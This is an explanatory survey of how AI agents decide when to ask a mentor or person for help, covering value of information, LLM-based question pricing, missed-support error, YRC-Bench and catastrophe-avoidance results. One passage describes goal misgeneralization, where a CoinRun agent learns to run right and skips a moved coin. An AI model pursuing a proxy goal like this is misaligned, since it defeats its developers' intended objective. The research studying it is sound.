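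This separates cases by the kind of help that would work, and it also means people intervene less often. When the robot had to put a cup in the right bin, people intervened in 6% of steps, counting each spoken question as one step. The rate was 16% when the robot asked for help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed, and 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in.

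## Estimating the value of asking: language-model agents and their users

The answer to KnowNo's question about a Coke or a Sprite is worthless if the user would accept either. The *value of information* measures how much an answer helps:

value of information = expected loss of the best choice now − expected loss of the best choice after the answer.

The first term is T. If the agent still makes the decision after hearing from the mentor, the second term is M. The value of information is then T − M, and the agent should ask when this value exceeds c.

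### When an answer would change nothing

Suppose an agent has to book a flight for its user. There is an even chance that a storm will close the airport, and a forecaster already knows whether it will. These are invented losses for three tickets:

| Ticket | Storm | No storm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Connecting | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Refundable | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

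If only the direct and connecting flights are available, the agent should book the direct one whatever the forecast. The expected loss is 0.50 both before and after the forecast, so the forecast has no value.

Now suppose the choice is between the direct flight and the refundable ticket. Without a forecast, the agent should buy the refundable ticket, so T is 0.30. If it learns that there will be no storm, it should switch to the direct flight. The expected loss after the forecast is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, or 0.20, so the forecast is worth 0.10. T was higher with the connecting flight, but the agent had no reason to ask in that case.

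Mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, doesn't distinguish the two situations either. If half of an ensemble's members give a storm probability 1 and the other half give it probability 0, the mutual information is log 2, its maximum, whichever tickets are on sale. Regret, E, is 0 with the connecting flight, because knowing which half is right wouldn't change the booking, but 0.10 with the refundable ticket.

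*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* applies its loss-based definition of uncertainty to new data, whose value is how much the agent expects them to reduce its uncertainty. Because the definition depends on the decision, two people with the same beliefs about the storm can have different amounts of uncertainty:

| Decision | Uncertainty now | After the forecast | Value of the forecast |
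|---|---|---|---|
| State a probability of a storm (logarithmic loss) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Guess a number, where a storm counts as 1 and no storm as 0 (squared error) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Book a direct or a connecting flight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Book a direct flight or a refundable ticket | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An agent that asks when entropy, the measure in the first row, is high is acting as if its job were to state probabilities.

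### Free advice and free decisions

In the table, the forecast never has a negative value. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, more generally, an agent that minimizes its expected loss never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions of the argument by Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson.

In the proof, L(a) is the expected loss of action a now, L(a | y) is its expected loss after answer y, and p(y) is the probability of that answer.

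1. Before the answer arrives, L(a) is the average of L(a | y) over the possible answers, weighted by p(y).
2. After answer y, the agent takes the action with the lowest loss, so its loss is at most L(a | y) for any fixed action a.
3. Averaging over the answers, the agent's expected loss is at most L(a). This holds for every a, including the action that looks best now.

The agent has to update its beliefs correctly, and asking must not change the outcome it asks about. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to answers that the agent isn't sure it can believe. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result can fail for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to give a single probability to each outcome.

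Good's theorem applies to advice the agent is free to ignore, but not to handing over the decision. In request 4 at the pharmacy, the agent would be wrong 22% of the time and the pharmacist 25%, so letting the pharmacist decide increases the expected loss by 0.03. Suppose instead that the agent hears the pharmacist's opinion and then decides, and that the pharmacist is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. If the agent leans towards filling the request and the pharmacist says to refuse it, the probability that refusing is right rises from 22% to 46%, so the agent should still fill it. The value of hearing the opinion is therefore 0, which is better than the −0.03 from handing over the decision but less than the 0.05 loss from interrupting the pharmacist.

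When should someone prefer that another person decides? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, answer this for a person who would hand over any decision at all, which they compare to granting power of attorney. The expert decides using the expert's own probabilities but the person's preferences. They prove that the person should want this exactly when the person *totally trusts* the expert:

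E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

In words, if you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, your own estimate should then be at least t too. You don't have to agree with the expert exactly. *Local Trust*, an online post based on the paper, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Your probability of rain once you hear it |
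|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 in 5 | 0% |

Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%. But if you learn only that her forecast is 75% or higher, your probability of rain is 75%, so you meet the condition there, as you do at her other forecasts. You should therefore prefer letting her decide any bet about rain to deciding it without her.

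A bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 72%. You think the chance is 40%, so on your own you would refuse the bet and gain nothing. If you let Alice decide, she would take it whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%, for an average gain of $1.20. You do best by hearing her forecast and deciding yourself, because you would then take the bet only when she says 100%, and gain $1.87 on average.

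To hand over one case, an agent needs only T − M > c for that case, not total trust. Total trust matters when a developer wants the mentor to take over a whole class of decisions, and a good average score doesn't establish it. In one example from Dorst and colleagues, a person expects the expert to have a lower squared error on every proposition, yet some decisions would go better without the expert.

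### A language model that prices its own questions

To use the value of information, an agent must predict what the mentor might say and what it would do next. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get these predictions from a language model:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, or to each possible diagnosis.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
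3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, and estimates the probabilities again after each answer.
4. The agent calculates the expected reward of its best action now and after each question, and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive. Otherwise it acts.

The method needs no confidence threshold, but a developer has to state the reward for a good result and the penalty for asking a question in the same units.

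Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent identified one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it chose among 15 diseases for a reward of 10. It also predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of the user's earlier choices, and shopped online from instructions with details such as size and color removed. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

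These are the scores for GPT-4.1 when each question costs 0.05. The first row matches a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Task | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 9.07 | 8.30 (ten questions every time) |
| Flights | 0.25 | 0.22 (two questions every time) |
| Shopping | 0.52 | 0.54 (never ask) |

The advantage is clearest in the flight result, where the agent did better than one that always asked two questions, although it asked only 0.82 on average. But simple rules can also do better than the new method. When the penalty for asking was 0.01, an agent that nearly always used up its questions scored 14.40 on the first task, compared with 14.14 for the new method.

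With this method, the stakes also affect when the agent stops asking. In one animal guessing game, it stopped after eight questions with only 55% confidence, because another question was worth no more than the penalty for asking it. Its guess, alpaca, was correct. In one medical case, the agent was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there with the wrong diagnosis. The value of another question was still 0.70, so this agent kept asking and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

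The paper's headline gain of 1.36 comes from Gemini on the animal and medical tasks at a question cost of 0.05. For the same setting, its appendix gives scores of 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for the best alternative, a gain of only 0.26. At higher question costs, the method did worse than the best alternative, by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where never asking was best.

An agent with accurate beliefs that asks only when the net value is positive would not expect to lose by asking. The loss when the penalty for asking was high therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. This may be because the agent picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals.

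Looking only one question ahead can cause the opposite error. Suppose the user needs a hotel only if a meeting runs into a second day and there is no friend to stay with, and each is independently true with probability one half. Booking is right one time in four, so the agent books nothing and has an expected loss of 0.25. If it asks about the meeting and learns that it will run over, booking is right half the time, which is no better than not booking. This question alone therefore has a value of 0, as does the question about the friend. Asking about the meeting, and then about the friend if the meeting will run over, would remove the whole loss of 0.25 at an average cost of 0.075, but an agent that values one question at a time would ask neither.

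### Missed support

The cost of a question is hard to state, and the costs in these experiments were assumptions rather than measurements of users' annoyance. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, replace the cost with a target, as selective prediction does for Chow's rule. They call any help from a person, tool or other model "support". Their *missed-support error* is

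P(the agent acts alone | support would have improved its output).

If support would improve the output in 200 cases out of 1,000, and the agent acts alone in 40 of those 200, the error is 20%. The other 800 cases don't count towards it. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a limit.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule asks when the probability that support would improve the output is above a threshold. To see why, take 100 cases containing 25 in which support would help, and a limit of 20%:

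| Cases | Probability that support helps | Cases where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 |

The agent may miss five of the 25 cases where support helps. It can stay within this limit by asking about the first 50 cases, with a threshold between 10% and 30%. If it swapped ten of the cases at 30% for ten at 10%, it would ask equally often, but those ten would include one case where support helps instead of three, and it would exceed the limit. If the limit falls partway through a group, the agent asks about a random share of that group.

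As in learned deferral, the rule depends on both the agent and the mentor and needs no decomposition.

### Why the agent must sometimes ask at random

The agent doesn't know the probability, so it uses a score, s, and learns the threshold, λ, as cases arrive. If s is at least λ, it always asks. If s is lower, it still asks with a small probability μ. Write p for the probability of asking in that case, which is 1 or μ. After asking, the agent finds out whether support helped. If it did, the new threshold is

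λ − (η / p) × ([s < λ](1 − p) − α),

where α is the target error, η sets the size of the steps, and [s < λ] is 1 if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the agent didn't ask, or support didn't help, the threshold stays the same.

With μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and a target of 20%, there are two possible changes:

- Support helps in a case above the threshold. The threshold rises by 0.01, so the agent will ask a little less often.
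- Support helps in a case below the threshold, which the agent asked about at random. The threshold falls by 0.35, so the agent will ask much more often.

The fall is large because one such discovery represents about ten cases, nine of which the agent never checked. Suppose support would help in 45 cases, 10 of which are below the threshold. On average, the agent asks about one of those 10, and the threshold falls by 0.35. The other 35 cases each raise it by 0.01, which cancels the fall. The agent has then missed 9 of the 45 cases, or 20%.

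Without random questions, the agent would see only cases above the threshold. Each time support helped, the threshold would rise, until the agent stopped asking.

Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, this one doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, and it holds even for a poor score. But it is loose. With the same μ and η, it ensures with 95% probability only that the error is at most 69 percentage points above the target after 1,000 cases where support would have helped, and at most about 6 points above it after 100,000 such cases. In the experiments, the error settled near the target much sooner than the guarantee implies.

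### Four tasks and three agents

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini on four tasks:

- **Diagnosis (DDXPlus).** The agent sees a patient's first symptoms. Support adds answers to follow-up questions, examination findings and laboratory results.
- **Questions about tables (WikiSQL).** Support lets the agent run database queries.
- **Household plans (VirtualHome).** A robot plans a chore. Support tells it where objects are and what to avoid.
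- **Competition mathematics (MATH).** A stronger model, from DeepSeek, answers the agent's questions without giving away the full solution.

Support counted as helpful if it brought a household plan closer to a reference plan or, in the other tasks, turned a wrong answer into a right one.

For comparison, the agents also produced a first answer and then decided for themselves whether to ask for support. The table gives percentages for two of the tasks. The "spoiled" column, calculated from the three columns before it, is the share of cases where a right answer became wrong after support.

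| Task and agent | Right alone | Right with support | Corrected | Spoiled | Agent chose to ask | Missed-support error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, Qwen | 37.4 | 36.9 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 23.4 | 70.8 |
| Diagnosis, Gemini | 49.8 | 76.5 | 34.1 | 7.4 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4o mini | 44.1 | 54.7 | 20.3 | 9.7 | 54.0 | 27.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 57.4 | 66.6 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 28.4 | 71.4 |
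| Mathematics, Gemini | 90.8 | 92.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 65.4 | 14.3 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 60.6 | 68.4 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 53.4 | 36.9 |

Some agents were very bad at choosing when to ask for support. Gemini asked for it on 47.1% of the diagnoses and missed 52.8% of the cases where it would have helped, about the same as the 52.9% it would have missed by asking at random. Qwen's choices in mathematics were also no better than random. Gemini asked for support on almost two thirds of the mathematics problems, although support corrected only 4.2% of its answers.

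The researchers used each agent's own missed-support error as the target for their method and compared how often it asked. They tried three kinds of score:

- **Confidence.** The agent estimates how likely it is that support would lead it to a different, correct answer.
- **Representation.** A simple model learns to predict whether support helps from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the input. It learns from the results each time the agent asks.
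- **Anchored.** The score starts from the agent's confidence, and the simple model learns a correction to it.

Representation scores led to fewer questions than the agent's own choices in all 12 pairings of task and agent, and anchored scores did so in 11. Confidence led to fewer questions in some pairings and many more in others. For Gemini's answers about tables and mathematics, confidence was about the same whether or not support would have helped. The anchored score did better than the representation score when confidence was informative and worse when it was misleading.

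In a further test on diagnosis with Gemini, the score worked about as well with only the input as with both the input and the agent's first answer. For this task, the agent could therefore decide whether to ask before doing any other work.

These results are good evidence that an agent can learn from experience when help is useful, even if it can't judge this by introspection. They are weaker evidence about high-stakes use, because the target errors ranged from 11% to 71%. The researchers also chose the settings that produced the fewest questions on separate test data, but they report that a wide range of settings gave similar results.

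### What a yes-or-no benefit leaves out

The missed-support error counts every improvement equally, whatever its size. Suppose asking the pharmacist has a 40% chance of correcting a mistake about the skin cream and a 2% chance of correcting one about the blood thinner. With the earlier losses of 1 and 100, the expected benefit is 0.4 for the cream and 2 for the blood thinner, but the agent would ask about the cream first because a correction is more likely there. Kiyani and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the benefit instead, but leave this to later work.

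The error also doesn't account for the harm that support can do. Extra medical evidence corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses but turned 11.1% from right to wrong, so the average gain was slightly negative. Good's theorem rules out an expected loss for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, which Qwen evidently did not do. When answers are either right or wrong, T − M is the probability that support corrects an answer minus the probability that it spoils one. A rule that uses only the probability of a correction can make an agent keep asking when support does more harm than good.

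A deployed agent may not know whether support helped. The experiments had correct answers to check against, but a pharmacy agent may see only that the pharmacist disagreed. Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting any change in the output as a benefit when the support is reliable. With Qwen's diagnoses, this would count answers that the support made worse as benefits.

When the agent acts alone, nobody sees what it would have done with support. The random questions are the only evidence about these cases, and with μ = 0.1 they cover one in ten. If serious mistakes are rare, the agent may make several before a random question reveals one. Raising μ reveals mistakes sooner but takes more of the mentor's time.

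Finally, all the agents in both sets of experiments are older than current frontier models. Newer models may be better at judging when they need help, and they may need it less often on tasks like these, since Gemini already solved 90.8% of the mathematics problems alone. But more capable models would still need to ask what a user wants. Dong and colleagues point out that a request to book a flight to London doesn't include the user's budget or preferred departure time, and no model can work these out without more information.

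## YRC-Bench: handover rules compared in 19 environments

Most of the rules so far need labelled examples, the mentor's past answers, or feedback on earlier questions from cases like those the agent will meet. A robot that moves to an unfamiliar building may have none of these. YRC-Bench, a collection of simulated games and robot tasks, compares deference rules in that situation. The agent masters one set of environments alone and then works in changed ones, where a mentor it has never worked with can take over. YRC stands for "yield and request control", because the agent decides at every step whether it or the mentor should have control.

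*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in February 2025. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), describes the setting as unsupervised because the agent never interacts with the mentor during training. It calls the agent a "novice" and the mentor an "expert".

### A coin in the wrong place

The benchmark grew out of an experiment with a single game, CoinRun, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and any other ending earns 0. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training, but could be anywhere in the test.

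An agent trained on the first version learns to run to the right. In the test, it can jump over the coin and keep going. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still moves through the level well, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The mentor was a second agent trained on the changed game. Across 1,000 levels, the first agent could ask the mentor for an action at any step. Trinh and colleagues began with five rules based on the agent's own action probabilities. Under one rule, the agent asked when its most probable action had a low probability, and under another, it asked when the entropy was high. The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the values seen in training, so a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask at about 20% of steps.

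All five rules beat playing without help, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent usually asked for help only after it had already made the mistake. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it came to the coin. An agent that has learned to run right can do so with high confidence even when its true T is large.

The researchers then used a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, to trigger handovers. It trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a fixed center, and a new input's distance from that center is its novelty score. With the raw screen image as input, the detector did barely better than action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better on the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network.

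Even so, it did only about as well as asking at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at each step clearly beat all five rules based on action probabilities at the same rate of asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it brings the mentor in early. For example, if one move by the mentor in any of the five steps before the coin is enough to steer the agent to it, an agent that asks only at the wall never gets that help, but one that asks at a random 20% of steps gets it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

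Two more rules were trained directly on the changed game, with the mentor present, to find out how much better a rule could be. A developer could not normally do this, so these rules serve as upper bounds. They did far better than all the others, and better than the mentor playing alone. The rule given the screen image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked at 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

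Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, because the agent could earn its reward in training without noticing the coin. If so, no calculation on those features can detect that the coin has moved. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts wouldn't help either if both estimates come from the same features.

### The environments and the rules

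YRC-Bench extends the comparison to 19 environments. Three are grid mazes from MiniGrid, eleven are video games from Procgen, and five are CLIPort tasks, in which a robot arm follows written instructions. The test versions have changes such as a different maze size, harder levels or new block colors. The CoinRun test changes the difficulty of the levels, so it doesn't repeat the moved-coin experiment.

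In the mazes and games, the mentors are agents that trained in the changed environments until they stopped improving. In the robot tasks, the mentor is a program with rules written for each task.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies in all:

- **Fixed rules (3).** The mentor always has control, never has it, or has it whenever a fair coin lands heads.
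- **Random asking (1).** The agent asks with a probability that the developer tunes in advance.
- **Confidence scores (5).** The agent asks when its top probability is low, when the margin between its two most probable actions is small, or when its entropy is high. The other two scores use the *logits*, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. One takes the highest logit and the other, called energy, combines them all through log Σ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of action k.
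- **Novelty detection (7).** Deep SVDD sees the raw observation, the agent's internal features, its action probabilities, or any combination of them.
- **Upper bounds (7).** Reinforcement learning trains the deference rule in the test conditions with the real mentor, using the same seven choices of input.

Logits contain some information that the probabilities lose. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The two cases therefore have the same top probability, margin and entropy, but different top logits and energies.

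None of these scores is designed to separate A from E. Deep SVDD comes closest to an epistemic estimate because it measures unfamiliarity. The confidence scores can trigger a handover even when either of two actions would be acceptable, as with KnowNo's question about a Coke or a Sprite.

### Scoring an episode

The score is the reward from the environment minus a price for every step on which the mentor has control. The price per step is

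α × R̄,

where R̄ is the mentor's average reward per step in the test environment and α is a number up to 1. At α = 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the mentor scores about zero on average, because it pays as much as the mentor earns.

Suppose the mentor usually earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. An agent reaches the coin after handing over 15 steps. Its score is 10 − 15 × 0.2 × α, or 10 − 3α. Danesh and colleagues use six prices, with α at 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The table shows this invented episode with three others:

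| Episode | Reward | Steps with the mentor | Score at α = 1/6 | Score at α = 1 | Average over six prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks early, reaches the coin | 10 | 15 | 9.50 | 7.00 | 8.25 |
| Asks at the wall, misses the coin | 0 | 15 | −0.50 | −3.00 | −1.75 |
| Leaves everything to the mentor | 10 | 50 | 8.33 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Never asks, misses the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark plots the average score against α and takes the area under the curve, which is much like averaging the score over the values of α. It uses 1,600 episodes at each value and resamples them to estimate the margin of error.

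This score applies the comparison between T − M and c to a sequence of decisions. The agent loses c at each step it hands over, but the benefit may come many steps later. In the first two rows, the agent hands over the same number of times, but it scores 8.25 in one and −1.75 in the other only because the timing differs.

### Rehearsing with a weaker agent

A developer has to choose a threshold before the agent works with the mentor or runs in the new environments. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating handovers in the training environments. The fully trained agent stands in for the mentor, since it has mastered those tasks. A weaker copy, trained by the same method on fewer tasks, stands in for the agent.

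1. Run the weakened agent for 64 episodes and record its confidence or novelty scores.
2. Take the percentiles of those scores from 0 to 100, in steps of 10, as candidate thresholds.
3. Try each threshold with the weakened agent and its stand-in mentor.
4. Keep the threshold with the best average reward after the price of asking.

Ideally, the weakened agent would do as badly in the training environments as the full agent will do in the new test environments. Matching them exactly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers accepted a weakened agent if its training score was at most half the full agent's training score and at most five times the full agent's test score. For example, if the full agent scores 8 in training and 2 in the test, the weakened agent may score up to 4. The developer therefore has to know roughly how badly the full agent will do in the test environments.

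The rehearsal worked well in most of the environments tested. Choosing thresholds under the real test conditions instead hardly improved the results, except in CoinRun and Bossfight. But the comparison excluded environments for which no suitable weakened agent could be built, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those. A threshold that suits a weakened agent may also be a poor fit for a fully trained one, because the weakened agent fails from too little training, while the fully trained agent may be confident and wrong in a new environment.

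### No rule wins everywhere

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal came first in 14, and fixed rules came first in the other 5. One of the four most successful methods was a fixed rule.

The number of first places is weak evidence of which rule is best, however. If the 16 methods, excluding the upper bounds, were equally good and luck decided each environment, the luckiest would typically win three or four. Similar methods, such as the five confidence scores, also split wins among themselves. The count does show that the sophisticated rules have no large, general advantage, and random asking beat them in several environments.

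In the first version of the paper, confidence scores did significantly better than novelty detection in 10 of 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. But in the moved-coin experiment, novelty detection on internal features had done better than action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence is often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves, and that novelty detection may be worth the extra computation when the change affects how things look. They tested only one novelty detector, so their result is weak evidence against novelty detection in general.

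Rules trained in the test conditions, which serve as upper bounds, performed much better than the usual candidate rules in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on one number is too simple and that developers should search among richer rules. This is plausible, but the upper-bound rules had also practiced with the real mentor in the test environments, so they could learn where this mentor helps, as in learned deferral. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of a more flexible rule.

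Upper bounds that included raw observations did better than those with only the agent's internal signals in 15 of 19 environments. This fits the moved-coin experiment. Training an agent only to work alone does little to make it keep information about when it will need help, so a deference rule should use raw observations as well as the agent's internal signals. The advantage of including raw observations was smaller in structured environments where the agent's features were already rich.

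### Choosing a rule for a new environment

An easy way to check any proposed rule is to compare it with an agent that asks equally often but at random. If the rule doesn't do better, the score behind it isn't improving the timing of the questions. A developer can run this check in rehearsal, along with several confidence scores, before building anything more complex.

Random asking looks less attractive when the mentor is human. An agent that hands over a random 30% of 50 steps switches control about 21 times, compared with twice if it hands over a single block of 15 steps in the middle. The benchmark penalizes both equally, although a person who takes over for a single step must first work out what is happening. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation of a software package for the same problem, adds a second penalty for each switch between agent and mentor, which would make the random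 rule much less attractive.

The mentors are also unusually good. They have mastered the test conditions, are always available and never tire, and the penalty for asking them stays the same throughout an episode. This is close to the setting that favors Chow's rule, but in some environments confidence scores still did no better than asking at random. This suggests that the scores are poor estimates of T after the environment changes.

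The scoring also caps the penalty for a mistake. In CoinRun, an agent that hits a monster loses the 10 points it might have earned, and then a new episode starts. An agent that asks for help at a random 30% of steps acts alone at any given dangerous step 70% of the time. It can still get a good average score in a video game, but this rule would be unacceptable where one wrong step causes irreparable harm.

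## Avoiding irreparable harm by asking in unfamiliar situations

Unlike an agent in a video game, a pharmacy agent that approves a fatal combination of medicines can't try again with the same patient. Most learning algorithms with proven performance try every action often enough to find the best one, and their proofs rely on later gains making up for early losses.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong when an agent gets no second chance. The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which. It can only guess, and it can't correct a wrong guess. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls such dead ends "traps". When traps are possible, no algorithm can guarantee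 good performance without further assumptions, even if the agent knows its environment is one of a few possibilities.

Researchers usually assume that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Some compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent itself reaches. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap is doing well, because all its actions there are equally bad.

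A mentor who knows which action leads to Hell can steer the agent away from it. The agent can then ask instead of exploring, but the deference rule has to work the first time the agent meets a dangerous situation.

### Small risks over many decisions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes N decisions in a row. In each round it sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then chooses. A "catastrophe" is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The payoff in round t, written μₜ, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round if there has been none so far. The probability of avoiding one altogether is the product

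μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_N.

Small risks multiply quickly:

| Risk per round | Chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 rounds | Chance of no catastrophe in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |

The usual aim in learning theory, an average loss that shrinks towards zero, is therefore too weak. Suppose an agent acts for N rounds and the risk of irreparable harm in each round is 1/√N. This risk falls as N grows, but at 10,000 rounds it is still 1% per round, and the agent has almost no chance of avoiding such harm throughout.

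Plaut and colleagues instead want two quantities to approach zero: the agent's *total* shortfall and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor. The shortfall, which they call regret, is the mentor's chance of getting through all N rounds minus the agent's. Unlike E, it compares the agent with the mentor.

The agent observes whether a catastrophe has happened, but never the probability of one, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

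### Why occasional questions may not be enough

In general, avoiding catastrophe conflicts with rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks shrinks toward zero, there are situations where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

Here is a version of their construction with numbers. There are two actions, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A coin flip for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the next.

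The agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which makes the agent's chance of getting through all of them about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy in this example has no pattern to learn. An agent can do better if it knows that the mentor follows some policy from a sufficiently simple family. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which every combination of answers matches some policy in the family. For example, the policies "renew if the dose is below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single dose, some limit allows it and another forbids it, but no limit forbids 20 mg and allows 40 mg. The agent can therefore infer the answers for many other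 doses from one answer about 30 mg. The family in the construction has a VC dimension of 10,000, and in the full proof this number grows without bound as N does.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both aims are achievable if the family has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated on a few values. If an adversary may choose every input, the family must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. These are standard conditions for learning when no mistake is catastrophic. When mistakes can be catastrophic, the result also requires a mentor and one more assumption, but not a simpler family.

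### Asking when no similar case exists

The extra assumption is *local generalization*. Suppose the agent copies what the mentor did in a different case. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe may then differ from the mentor's, but by no more than

L × (distance between the two cases),

where L is a constant. The agent can use this to decide when to ask:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and notes which action that policy recommends.
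2. It searches a list of earlier questions for the most similar case in which the mentor chose the same action.
3. If that case is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks, follows the answer and adds the new case to the list.
4. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.
5. In a small random share of rounds it asks anyway, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

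Suppose the pharmacy agent compares requests only by daily dose, with a threshold of 5 mg. The pharmacist has approved a renewal at 20 mg and refused one at 40 mg.

| New request | Recommended action | Nearest case with that answer | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 mg | renew | 2 mg away | act |
| 30 mg | renew | 10 mg away | ask |
| 38 mg | renew | 18 mg away | ask |
| 38 mg | refuse | 2 mg away | act |

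In the third row, the agent has seen a very similar request, which the pharmacist refused. An ordinary novelty detector would not flag 38 mg and would let the agent renew.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the harm from each departure. If L is 0.0001 per milligram, a mistake within 5 mg adds at most 0.0005 to the risk of catastrophe, so 20 such mistakes add at most 0.01. For a longer run, the developer sets a smaller threshold, so the total shortfall can shrink as N grows.

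The rate of asking falls slowly when cases have many features. In the 2025 version of the algorithm, the share of rounds with a question falls roughly in proportion to

N^(−1/(2d + 2)),

where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a rate of about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. Halving the rate with ten features would take about four million times as many rounds. The list has to include a case near every input the agent might meet, and the number of cases this takes grows exponentially with d. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, such as a pharmacy's past decisions, so that it doesn't have to build the whole list from questions.

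### When actions change what happens next

The 2024 result evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. In the 2025 paper, the agent's actions determine which state comes next, the agent cannot leave some states, and nobody resets it. The agent must earn reward as well as stay safe.

Here the researchers compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate course. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the difference counts against the agent in every remaining round.

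They prove that the same algorithm still works. Roughly, suppose the agent's choices give it a total probability δ of leaving the course the mentor would have taken. Leaving it loses at most 1 unit of reward per round, so the expected loss over N rounds is at most about δN, or δ per round. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, that bound is about 100 units in total, or 0.01 per round. If an algorithm drives δ to zero, its average loss therefore also goes to zero.

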